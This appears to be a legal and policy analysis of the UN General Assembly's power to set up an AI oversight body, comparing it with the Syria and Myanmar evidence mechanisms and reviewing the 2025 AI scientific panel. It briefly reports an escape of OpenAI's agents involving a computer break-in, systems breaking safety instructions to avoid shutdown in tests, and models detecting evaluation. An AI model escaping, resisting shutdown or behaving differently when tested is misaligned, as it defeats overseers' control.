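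This argument is weaker than Russia's. The Assembly told the Human Rights Council to address human rights violations, which is difficult to do without finding out what happened. The Council has been creating inquiries since its first year, when it sent one to Lebanon. The Assembly has also welcomed the Myanmar mechanism, and so has accepted what its subsidiary did. The mechanism has no end date, but the Charter does not require one.

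Myanmar has also called the mechanism a "grave negative precedent" for letting political organs act as quasi-prosecutors, according to Ramsden. This is a reasonable policy concern, because governments choose which countries to investigate and tend to spare their friends. But this selectivity does not make the mechanism's work prosecution, because a court still has to decide whether anyone is guilty.

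### Domestic affairs and the Security Council's agenda

Article 2(7) of the Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. According to Stahn, UN practice has established that investigating and prosecuting atrocities is not automatically a domestic matter.

No comparable practice exists for AI. A government could argue that how a company on its territory tests an unreleased model is a domestic matter until its effects cross a border. The best reply is that asking questions is not intervention, and that Article 14 covers any situation likely to harm the general welfare "regardless of origin". A model that can help people make a pathogen endangers neighbouring countries wherever it was trained. Still, sponsors would be wise to write a mandate that covers all states and developers,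 because a resolution aimed at one American or Chinese laboratory would look much more like interference.

Syria's argument from Article 12 is stronger on the text than in practice. Even if creating an organ is a decision and Article 12 restricts only recommendations, the Syria resolution also "calls upon" all states to cooperate, which is a recommendation about Syria. The argument fails because of how the Assembly and the Security Council have behaved since 1945. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice observed that the two organs increasingly deal with the same matter in parallel, and treated this as accepted practice. Pues likewise concludes that the meaning of Article 12 has shifted.

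The Security Council's September 2026 meeting on AI safety was a general debate about a technology, which is hardly a "dispute or situation". Even if it were one, the 2004 opinion would rebut any claim by opponents of an AI body that the meeting proves the Council is already dealing with the matter.

### Uniting for Peace

In 1950, during the Korean War, the Assembly tried to give itself a way around the veto with its Uniting for Peace resolution, which passed by 52 votes to five with two abstentions. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly must then consider the matter immediately, if necessary in an emergency special session. It may recommend collective measures, including armed force if there is a breach of the peace or act of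 aggression. The Assembly created the 1956 force for Egypt in such a session, and it invoked the resolution again in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The 1950 resolution lets the Assembly meet quickly but does not empower it to give orders. Pues argues that the resolution failed to secure powers for the Assembly equivalent to those in Chapter VII, and that practice has since moved towards measures that do not involve force. The sponsors of the Syria mechanism did not use it. They acted in a regular session, and their text cites neither the resolution nor a specific article of the Charter as its basis.

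A permanent AI body would not need Uniting for Peace either, and sponsors who relied on it would have to argue that AI already threatens the peace. The procedure could be useful after a serious incident if a permanent member vetoed a Security Council response. The Assembly could then meet at short notice and recommend that states suspend a dangerous system.

### Scholars who think the Assembly can do more

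Several scholars think the Assembly could create a criminal tribunal. Stahn reports that Beth Van Schaack, a former US ambassador for global criminal justice, has written that this would "break new ground" but is possible. Rebecca Barber, a scholar of the Assembly's powers, finds an arguable basis for it in the Assembly's implied powers. Ramsden reasons that if the Assembly may recommend military measures, it should also be able to enforce its will against a person accused of international crimes. This last argument is weak because a tribunal would need its own authority over the defendant, whereas when the Assembly recommends force, willing states supply both the soldiers and the legal authority to send them.

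In 2014, a UN inquiry on North Korea found a better source for that authority. Any state may try crimes against humanity committed anywhere, so states could pool this right in a tribunal created by the Assembly. But this argument does not apply to AI, because no rule lets every state prosecute a company for training an unsafe model. Even a tribunal for crimes against humanity would have trouble getting custody of defendants. Experts advising the UN on Cambodia accepted in 1999 that a court created by the Assembly would depend on states complying voluntarily.

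For AI, the more relevant question is whether states must cooperate with an Assembly inquiry. Article 2(5) obliges members to give the UN "every assistance in any action it takes". The legal scholar Blaine Sloan argued that creating a subsidiary organ is such an action. Ramsden does not accept this as current law, because most lawyers apply the duty only to Security Council action and UN inquiries tend to treat cooperation as voluntary. He thinks the law could change if the Assembly formally adopted the broader reading and enough states accepted it.

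Ramsden also sees a duty to cooperate emerging in human rights law. The Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states should cooperate in good faith with international investigations into possible violations of the right to life. If an AI system killed people, an Assembly body whose mandate covered the right to life could cite that statement. The statement would be of little use in a case like the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, where the known harm was a computer break-in. It is also not strictly binding, and China has never ratified the treaty.

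### Which AI tasks an Assembly body could lawfully perform

No court has considered an Assembly body for AI, so the table below applies the reasoning of the 1954 and 1962 opinions by analogy.

| Task | Could an Assembly body do it? | Legal basis | Where lawyers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising research | Yes | Articles 10, 13 and 22 | Very little |
| Receiving incident reports | Yes, if reporting is voluntary | Articles 10, 14 and 22 | Whether Article 2(5) could ever oblige states to report |
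| Requesting company data | Yes, but it could not compel an answer | Articles 10, 14 and 22 | Whether approaching a company against its government's wishes is intervention |
| Inspecting by consent | Yes | Article 22 and the 1962 opinion | Whose consent is necessary, and whether it can be withdrawn midway |
| Inspecting without consent | No | It would take a treaty or a Chapter VII decision | Whether a general duty to cooperate could develop; this alone would not give inspectors a right of entry |
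| Ordering a halt | No, though the Assembly could recommend one | Chapter VII for an order; Articles 10, 11 and 14 for a recommendation | How far the Assembly can make authoritative findings that a practice is unlawful |
| Imposing sanctions | No, though the Assembly could recommend them | Article 41 for an order; Articles 10, 11 and 14 for a recommendation | Whether a recommendation excuses a state that breaks another treaty by following it |

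Requests for company data would probably cause the most trouble. The Court's remarks about consent concerned states, and frontier developers are private companies. If a developer wanted to send test results to the body in Geneva but its government objected, UN law would probably allow the body to receive them, just as the Syria mechanism receives documents that the Syrian government wanted to keep secret. The company could still break national laws on exports or state secrets by sending them, and the UN could not protect it from prosecution at home.

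Site visits would need the government's permission as well as the company's, because UN officials would be working on the state's territory. If the developer's headquarters were in one country and its data centre in another, the body might need both governments to agree. A government could also withdraw its permission later. Egypt told the UN in May 1967 to withdraw the emergency force. The Secretary-General complied, and war with Israel began less than three weeks later.

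The Assembly can do slightly more about a halt than the "no" in the table suggests. In its opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that the Assembly can sometimes adopt resolutions that "make determinations or have operative design". The Assembly had terminated South Africa's mandate to govern Namibia, a territory for which the UN had a special responsibility. The UN has no such responsibility for data centres, but the Assembly could declare that releasing a certain kind of model is reckless. Governments could use that finding to justify their own laws, though it would not oblige a developer to stop.

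An AI body would be easier to defend legally than the Syria mechanism in one respect. Its investigators could establish why a safeguard failed without building a case against anyone, so Russia's complaint about prosecutorial work would not apply. The sponsors would lose this advantage if they asked the body to decide whether a company had broken the law. They should instead ask it to collect, preserve and analyse information about serious incidents, identify technical causes and report to the Assembly with recommendations.

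The resolution should only "call upon" governments and companies to cooperate, and should state that inspectors need consent to enter a site. It should also set out the body's main powers, so that nobody can accuse the Secretary-General of inventing them later. Russia also complained that the Syria mechanism's terms of reference left procedural guarantees to rules the mechanism would write itself. An AI mandate could meet that objection by giving developers the right to see and answer draft findings about their systems before the body publishes them.

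## What the 2025 AI panel is allowed to do

The Assembly has already written one mandate for AI, in resolution 79/325, and it is well within the legal limits. The AI panel may summarise research, but it cannot open an investigation, demand a document or tell governments what to do.

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. Member states took it up in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. They then needed almost another year to settle the terms.

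### The mandate, clause by clause

The UN General Assembly asked the panel for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The main limit is that these assessments cover existing research. Members can compare published tests of AI models, but they have no instruction to run their own.

The panel's members must summarize their work in one report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they can write that no known method reliably keeps an AI agent within its instructions, but they can't tell governments to ban agents. Between reports, they may publish thematic briefs on subjects they choose.

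Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call for candidates and propose 40 names to the Assembly. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Members must keep those disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them.

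The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 it chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can comment at those briefings but do not vote on the panel's report.

Under the last clause, the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue these arrangements when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Since the clause sets no expiry date, the panel will probably continue if states do nothing. The members' terms run until February 2029, but a majority could change the panel's mandate or close it before then.

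The difference from an investigative body is easiest to see beside the 2016 resolution on Syria.

| | AI panel | Syria mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | Synthesise, analyse, present | Collect, consolidate, preserve, analyse, prepare |
| Material | Existing research | Evidence of serious crimes |
| Product | Public reports and briefs | Case files |
| Main users | Governments at the Global Dialogue | Courts and prosecutors |

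The AI panel and the Syria mechanism both analyse evidence, but only the Syria mechanism can collect and preserve it. Suppose an employee of a frontier developer offered the AI panel the logs of an agent that had escaped from a test. Members could talk to the employee, because the resolution allows them to consult outside experts informally. But nothing instructs them to store the logs, prove that nobody had altered them or pass them to a regulator. The Assembly also called on all states to cooperate with the Syria mechanism, but it did not ask anyone to give the AI panel information.

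### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025) records the statements that followed. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant to new technology. Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this did not mean it had given up its priorities, such as help with building AI capacity.

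The United States did not block the text, although it objected to other things that day. It called for a recorded vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it.

The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list 117 to two, with two abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Russia, China and America's European allies voted yes, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

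The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

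The legal objection to the panel is weak, since Article 13 of the UN Charter covers studies and a panel that summarises research doesn't regulate anyone. The political objection is more reasonable, because if most governments accept the panel's account of a risk, they may write rules based on it, and American companies would be among the first affected.

Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said that well-governed AI could improve education, health and public services. Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, which had led the negotiations with Spain, replied that AI requires forms of governance that no state can build alone. The United Kingdom's representative was more guarded and urged the members to agree on procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, then publish them.

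Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia nominated. Its representative said this person helped run a leading Russian state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without opposing the rest.

The final list covers 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the rules allow, although the United States objected more strongly than any other government.

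### Independence from governments

Tony Oweke negotiated for the developing countries' bloc before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel's independence from governments was one of the contentious points. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

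The richer countries largely prevailed. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to government nominees, but no government body sits above the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council could review the yearly report and add footnotes to it, to give the science some political backing. The final resolution contains no such council.

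The best-known alternative is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Once a government has approved a sentence, it will find it awkward to dismiss it later. But each reporting cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke writes that the approval sessions have grown harder as climate change has become more politicised.

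AI changes too fast for a six-year reporting cycle. The AI panel published its first report less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members, which would have been impossible if 193 governments had negotiated the wording. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to any of the findings, so American officials can ignore the report without contradicting anything they have signed.

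### Independence from companies and from the UN

Negotiators agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Industry funds a large share of AI research, and Oweke argues that this favours commercial uses over work on AI's effects on society. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. They presumably know things about frontier systems that university researchers don't, and the panel would have lost that knowledge by excluding them. The limit of two members per affiliation keeps any one company from dominating but does not cap the industry's total share.

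Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that, as safeguards, members continuously disclose conflicts of interest, keep deliberations confidential and restrict who can attend meetings or see documents (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

Critics want more of this made public. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel named its donors but published no declarations of its members' interests, though they stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Dignum, who sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and her colleagues recommend that the panel publish its members' declarations. Ukraine's complaint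 supports their case, since a published declaration would have let other governments judge the Russian nominee's ties.

Oweke describes the UN's own agencies as competing for mandates and shrinking donations, sometimes by giving self-serving advice on the rules. Governments therefore wanted these agencies to provide only administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to leave this work to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies.

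That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. The United Nations says the office does not direct the scientific work and that no UN official reviews or approves the findings. Tucker and colleagues still want a firmer separation, because the office has its own policy goals.

### No rules of procedure

The resolution does not explain how the panel should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague text because it was politically convenient. All member states together decide the rules for the IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity. The AI panel's members had to write their own rules while preparing their first report.

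The panel set up seven working groups, one for each domain of its report, and each member ranked the groups they wanted to join. All members could attend the other groups' meetings and read their drafts. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to make urgent decisions.

At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April 2026, members discussed what to do if one member's objection to a conclusion threatened to hold up the whole report. They agreed that every member would read the final text and either sign off or have their disagreement recorded at the end. Bengio told the Assembly that this means nobody can veto the majority's view. No member recorded a dissent.

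This is a sensible rule, but unanimity among 40 experts on such a disputed subject needs explanation. Ressa gave part of the explanation when she said that consensus pushes a text towards the centre, and described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues argue that the report smooths over disagreement, even though documenting it is part of the panel's job. They want the report to set out competing views and the strength of the evidence for each. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the members agreed on a point or dropped the parts they disagreed about.

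### What the panel found

The panel first met on 3 March 2026. After a meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online, it published a report on 1 July that it called preliminary. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The main conclusion of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. It cites research showing that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. There is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Tests are also becoming less informative, because models score almost perfectly on many older ones, may have memorised the answers to others, and can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

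The panel also describes a very concentrated industry. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. A few private firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and model releases. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

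Developing countries had asked for attention to benefits as well as risks, and the report covers both. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software changed "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides" in a sentence.

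A yearly report on this subject will always be somewhat out of date. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for its mostly software tasks, just below the panel's range. Thematic briefs, such as the one on the July escape of OpenAI's agents, can cover some developments between reports.

### Missing evidence and access to developers' systems

The panel sees an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. In several areas it declined to draw confident conclusions. Researchers can't yet say whether the time AI saves on particular tasks will make whole economies more productive. They know that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but poorly understand how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. More than 40 types of instrument for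 governing AI exist, from laws to voluntary codes, but there is little evidence about which work.

Better research could close some of those gaps, but companies hold some of the evidence. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else and largely design the safety tests they apply to themselves. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that, without independent testing of the kind regulators require for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

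The report describes how researchers can train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, an independent evaluator could check this method only if the developer allowed access to that activity. A panel that reads published research cannot arrange that access.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of inconsistency, because it criticises developers for testing themselves but bases many of its claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. They are right that the panel should explain how it corrects for this. It could, for instance, mark every figure that comes from a company describing its own product. But much of the problem comes from the mandate. If the panel may only summarise existing research, much of which companies produce, it cannot produce more independent evidence itself.

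### How far "non-prescriptive" goes

Governments disagreed about what they wanted from the panel, even after adopting its mandate by consensus. At the June briefing, Uruguay's representative asked, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. China's representative hoped for recommendations that countries could act on. India's representative wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and not prescribe policy.

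Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations. He said that if it did, it would quickly become politicised and struggle to stick to the evidence. The European Union and the United Kingdom then reasonably asked how the panel would tell governments that its findings clearly called for action.

The July report states needs without telling any particular government how to meet them. The panel calls AI agents "a step change that demands action" and says incident-reporting rules must take account of who controlled an agent. It also describes a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as a promising option. A strict reader could call some of this prescriptive. In practice, the mandate prevents the panel from drafting a rule or naming a government or company that should change its behaviour, but allows it to explain why current rules are inadequate.

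### The first Global Dialogue

The Assembly created the Global Dialogue so that governments could discuss what to do about such findings. Most of the UN's members attended the first one, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

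The United States objected to the whole arrangement but took part, sending only working-level officials. A White House adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Under the resolution, the co-chairs draft a summary of each Dialogue. It is their own account, so no government has to agree with it. The first summary covers the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. It also records calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, so that those countries can help shape AI as well as use it.

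The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' preference matters for building an Assembly majority for AI oversight because they cast the votes. A proposal for investigators alone would probably win support from fewer developing countries than one that also trained their experts to test AI systems.

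Tanner and colleagues also summarise an off-the-record discussion of the Dialogue, held two weeks after it. Several participants were fairly positive, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear, and noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. The resolution provides for a meeting every year, but it sets locations only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the later ones open to the same review as the panel.

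The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be harder because states will have to negotiate a shared position, whereas in Geneva they only had to make speeches. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The exclusion of military AI

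The Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain" in the preamble to resolution 79/325. The panel has applied this limit strictly, leaving out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. At the June briefing, Russia's representative insisted that the report deal only with non-military uses.

The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw because soldiers and civilians can use the same models. The panel may study how criminals use an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers, but not how an army uses the same agent for the same attack. It presumably may not study a frontier developer's contracts with a defence ministry either, even if those contracts affect how the company tests a model it also sells to the public.

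The Assembly deals with military AI through separate resolutions. One of two resolutions from December 2024 led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025 on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The other asked the Secretary-General to gather and report governments' views on the wider military uses of AI, and neither resolution created a scientific panel.

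### Science panels on nuclear weapons and radiation

The Assembly has no general rule against studying military technology. In December 2024 it also created a panel of 21 independent scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, and to report in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against the study but could not veto it. The military exclusion in the AI mandate was therefore a political choice. The Assembly could drop it by majority vote, though it might lose the support of Russia and other states that want the limit.

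In 1955, when the nuclear powers were testing bombs in the open air, the Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Its task was closer to what AI oversight needs than the 2025 panel's is. Its members were 15 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and each sent scientists. Besides reviewing published papers, the committee was told by the Assembly to gather the radiation measurements that governments supplied. Its early reports on fallout helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

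The Assembly could give the AI panel a similar power to receive unpublished data from governments and companies. The panel would probably receive less data than the radiation committee did. Fallout crossed borders, so Sweden or Japan could measure it at home without asking the United States or the Soviet Union. But a foreign government can't test an unreleased AI model unless the developer or host state provides access.

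## Getting evidence without the power to demand it

The Syria and Myanmar mechanisms started work without access to the countries they were investigating. The two governments held much of the best evidence, such as military orders and prison files, but rejected the mechanisms as unlawful and refused to share it.

Both mechanisms have still built large collections of evidence, by approaching people and organisations that the two governments did not control.

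### Agreements with states and civil society

By the end of 2025 the Syria mechanism (IIIM) had 108 cooperation frameworks, which are standing arrangements for sharing information and working together. Of these, 72, or two thirds, were with civil society organisations (IIIM, 2025). Syrian groups had been documenting crimes throughout the war, and the mechanism has drawn heavily on their files and contacts.

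The other 36 frameworks are with states, UN bodies and international organisations. In 2018, for example, the mechanism signed a memorandum with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. The OPCW has since given the mechanism material from its investigation of a chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, according to IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026).

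The number of agreements is a poor measure of how much evidence the mechanism received, because one partner may supply an archive and another a single document. The mechanism processed 96 batches of evidence in 2025, but that figure isn't much more informative, because a batch can be a full hard drive or the record of one interview.

The Myanmar mechanism (IIMM) reports the number of its sources instead. It had nearly 1,300, according to IIMM's *Report of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar* (2025). A year later it had more than 1,600 and had collected over 750 witness testimonies, according to Koumjian (2026), *Statement at the 63rd Regular Session of the Human Rights Council*.

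Most of those witnesses live in other states, whose governments can decide whether UN investigators may interview them there. The mechanism has cooperation arrangements with 12 states, and even friendly governments can take years to complete one. France signed a convention with the mechanism in June 2024, but it entered into force only on 1 July 2026, as IIMM reports. The mechanism can now ask for access to witnesses and information in France, and French authorities can ask for the mechanism's evidence for their own cases. Austria and Belgium changed their laws in 2024 to allow similar cooperation.

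An AI body would face the same delays if it waited for an incident before negotiating. It would do better to ask governments in advance for permission to interview people on their territory, including former employees of frontier developers.

### Witnesses outside the country

Bangladesh has given the Myanmar mechanism its most important access to witnesses. More than a million Rohingya refugees live there, and the government lets investigators meet them in the camps around Cox's Bazar. Investigators take detailed, signed statements and send them encrypted to the mechanism's database.

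At first the interviews covered everything a survivor had experienced. After several years the mechanism had plenty of evidence about what happened in particular villages, so it began to look for witnesses who could link the crimes to individuals. Evidence of that link, which lawyers call linkage evidence, is much harder to find. A farmer who saw soldiers burn a village may describe their uniforms but is unlikely to know which officer gave the order.

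Former soldiers can fill some of that gap. Defectors have told the mechanism about chains of command, deployments, weapons and direct orders. Their accounts are probably the closest thing it has to the army's own files, though a defector knows only part of the organisation and may want to play down his own role.

Witnesses keep some control over their evidence after the interview. The Myanmar mechanism passes material to a court or prosecutor only if the source has agreed to share it with that authority. Someone might agree to help the International Criminal Court but not the police of the country where they are seeking asylum. Before sharing material, staff also check whether doing so could endanger anyone named in it. These rules slow the work and prevent some evidence from being shared, but fewer people would risk talking without them.

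The Syria mechanism showed that investigators can learn a great deal without entering a country. On 6 December 2024, two days before Assad fell, it published an analysis of torture in more than 100 government detention facilities. The analysis used over 300 witness interviews, medical evidence and the government's own documents, as IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* (2026) recounts. It also drew on the Caesar files, photographs of dead detainees that a defector had smuggled out of Syria.

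The mechanism could establish that torture was systematic because so many former detainees, held in different places, described the same abuses. It released only a redacted version, partly to protect witnesses and partly because some sources had not consented to publication.

### Checking images, posts and documents

Both mechanisms also use open-source evidence, which is material that anyone can find or buy, such as social media posts, news footage and satellite images. In Myanmar, some perpetrators have filmed themselves killing prisoners and put the videos online. Such material is plentiful, but people also post fakes, old footage with new captions, and copies that have lost all information about their origin.

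Suppose someone posts a video of an air strike on a school. Investigators would start with geolocation, comparing the buildings, roads and hills in the video with satellite images to find the place. They would then use chronolocation, working out the time of filming from shadows, weather and other clues. Satellite images from before and after that date might show whether the school was damaged around then. Finally, they would look for witnesses who could say what kind of aircraft it was and whether any soldiers were nearby.

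The Myanmar mechanism has combined evidence in this way to identify some of the military units responsible for air attacks and the bases they flew from. One of its reports also used company ownership records, videos, social media posts and witness accounts to show how a private firm gave the security forces material support during the 2017 attacks on the Rohingya.

A genuine file can be useless in court if nobody can show where it came from. Investigators therefore record its provenance, which means who created it, who has held it since and how it reached them. They also examine its metadata, the information stored with a file, such as the date and device. The Myanmar mechanism includes checks on metadata in the packages it sends to courts and prosecutors. After eight years of collecting, the Syria mechanism still assigns staff to find out more about the origins of material it already holds.

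The table compares the main kinds of evidence by who can withhold them and what they usually leave unproved.

| Evidence | Who can withhold it | What it usually leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with refugees | The witness and the host state | Who gave the orders |
| Interviews with defectors | The defector and the host state | What happened outside their own unit |
| Satellite images | The company or state that owns them | Who caused the damage, and why |
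| Public posts | Nobody, until the user or platform deletes them | Who made the file, and whether it is complete |
| Files from civil society groups | The group and its sources | Often the full chain of custody |
| Official archives | The government | Crimes that officials never wrote down |

The methods in the first five rows work well for documenting violence that thousands of people saw, but much less well for documenting decisions made inside an office. Most AI evidence concerns such decisions. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show what its computers are training or whether a safety test failed.

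### Syria before and after Assad

The clearest example of a gap that outside evidence could not fill is from the Syria mechanism (IIIM). In February 2026, it reported that it had paused work on its case file on chemical and conventional attacks in 2017. To finish the file, staff needed government archives and witnesses inside Syria, and more material from the OPCW's fact-finding mission. They worked instead on tasks they could complete, such as improving the evidence already in the repository.

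The mechanism began to gain access to Syria only when the government changed. It had been asking Assad's officials for cooperation since it started work, but they had never replied. After rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, the new authorities invited it in, and within 48 hours its head, Robert Petit, was leading a small delegation to Damascus. At a single site he found what he called "mountains of government documentation". He warned that there was little time to secure such sites before the papers disappeared.

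The new government welcomed the mechanism but did not give it free access. In May 2025 the mechanism asked for permission to open an office in Damascus, and later asked to station one liaison officer there in the meantime. Both requests were still pending in February 2026. Staff visited almost every month but needed separate approval for each mission's activities. Still, with considerable help from Syrian officials, they began collecting evidence inside Syria for two requests from other states, one about Assad's detention system and one about chemical weapons.

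The mechanism's access to Syria improved that spring. In April 2026 Petit told the Assembly that Syria had authorised investigative work on its territory, including access to a detention facility, and that the mechanism could send an evidence officer to Damascus. In June the mechanism's staff trained Syrian officials in Damascus to plan investigations and interview witnesses. In August Petit discussed evidence management with Syria's transitional justice commission, according to the state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *Syria, international mechanism discuss cooperation on evidence, transitional justice*).

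Even so, IIIM's *Strengthening cooperation across borders is critical to advancing accountability* (2026) reports that by 2 September the two sides were still discussing a cooperation framework that would give technical staff an operational presence in the country. Nearly two years after Assad's fall, the mechanism could work in Syria, but no formal agreement guaranteed that it could continue.

A Damascus court sentenced eight senior officials to death, seven of them in their absence. The International Bar Association's *Justice for Syria* explained in September 2026 that, under UN rules, the verdict has effectively frozen the mechanism's ability to share evidence files with Syrian prosecutors. The mechanism can still give Damascus training and advice, but not the files that prosecutors would presumably find most useful, so it has less to offer in return for access to the archives.

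The mechanism's legal powers played no part in Syria's change of government. The mechanism benefited from the change because it already had trained staff, a secure database and a list of the evidence it lacked. But eight years is a long time to wait for an archive, and officials who expect to lose power may destroy their records first.

### Myanmar's continuing refusal

Myanmar has had no comparable opening. IIMM reports that the country's authorities have answered none of its more than two dozen requests for information and access. In its latest requests, the mechanism sought details of specific air strikes and any record that the air force had investigated them or disciplined anyone. The foreign ministry responded publicly in a September 2026 statement that the air force had attacked only military targets, as the Burmese news outlet DVB reported in *Myanmar regime rejects UN investigation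 into election airstrikes and atrocities* (2026).

Requests like these are worth sending even when nobody expects a reply. The mechanism must look for evidence that might clear a suspect as well as evidence of guilt, and the requests help it show a court that it asked for the army's account. Some armed groups fighting in Myanmar have been more forthcoming, giving details of alleged crimes, suspects and their own disciplinary procedures. The National Unity Government, formed by opponents of the 2021 military coup, also shared detailed information about an investigation it conducted.

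Several governments outside Myanmar have also kept investigators from witnesses. IIMM says that it lacks direct access to witnesses in other states in the region, and that key states in Asia and the Pacific do not cooperate. This is a serious loss, because many of the witnesses and much of the evidence are there. Bangladesh has an obvious interest in helping, because it wants the refugees to be able to go home. A government that trades with Myanmar's army or fears a quarrel with it may see only disadvantages.

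The mechanism has tried to make up for this by negotiating more flexibly and relying more on open sources. Its capacity for open-source work then shrank when a donor withdrew. Remote methods are cheaper than field missions but still require analysts who read Burmese.

### Facebook's Myanmar data

The closest parallel to AI is a case in which a company, rather than a government or a witness, held the evidence. In 2018 Facebook took down pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, many of them for contributing to ethnic violence, and kept copies of what it removed. A court can find genocide only if the perpetrators intended to destroy a group, and officers' public posts and private messages about the Rohingya could help show that intent.

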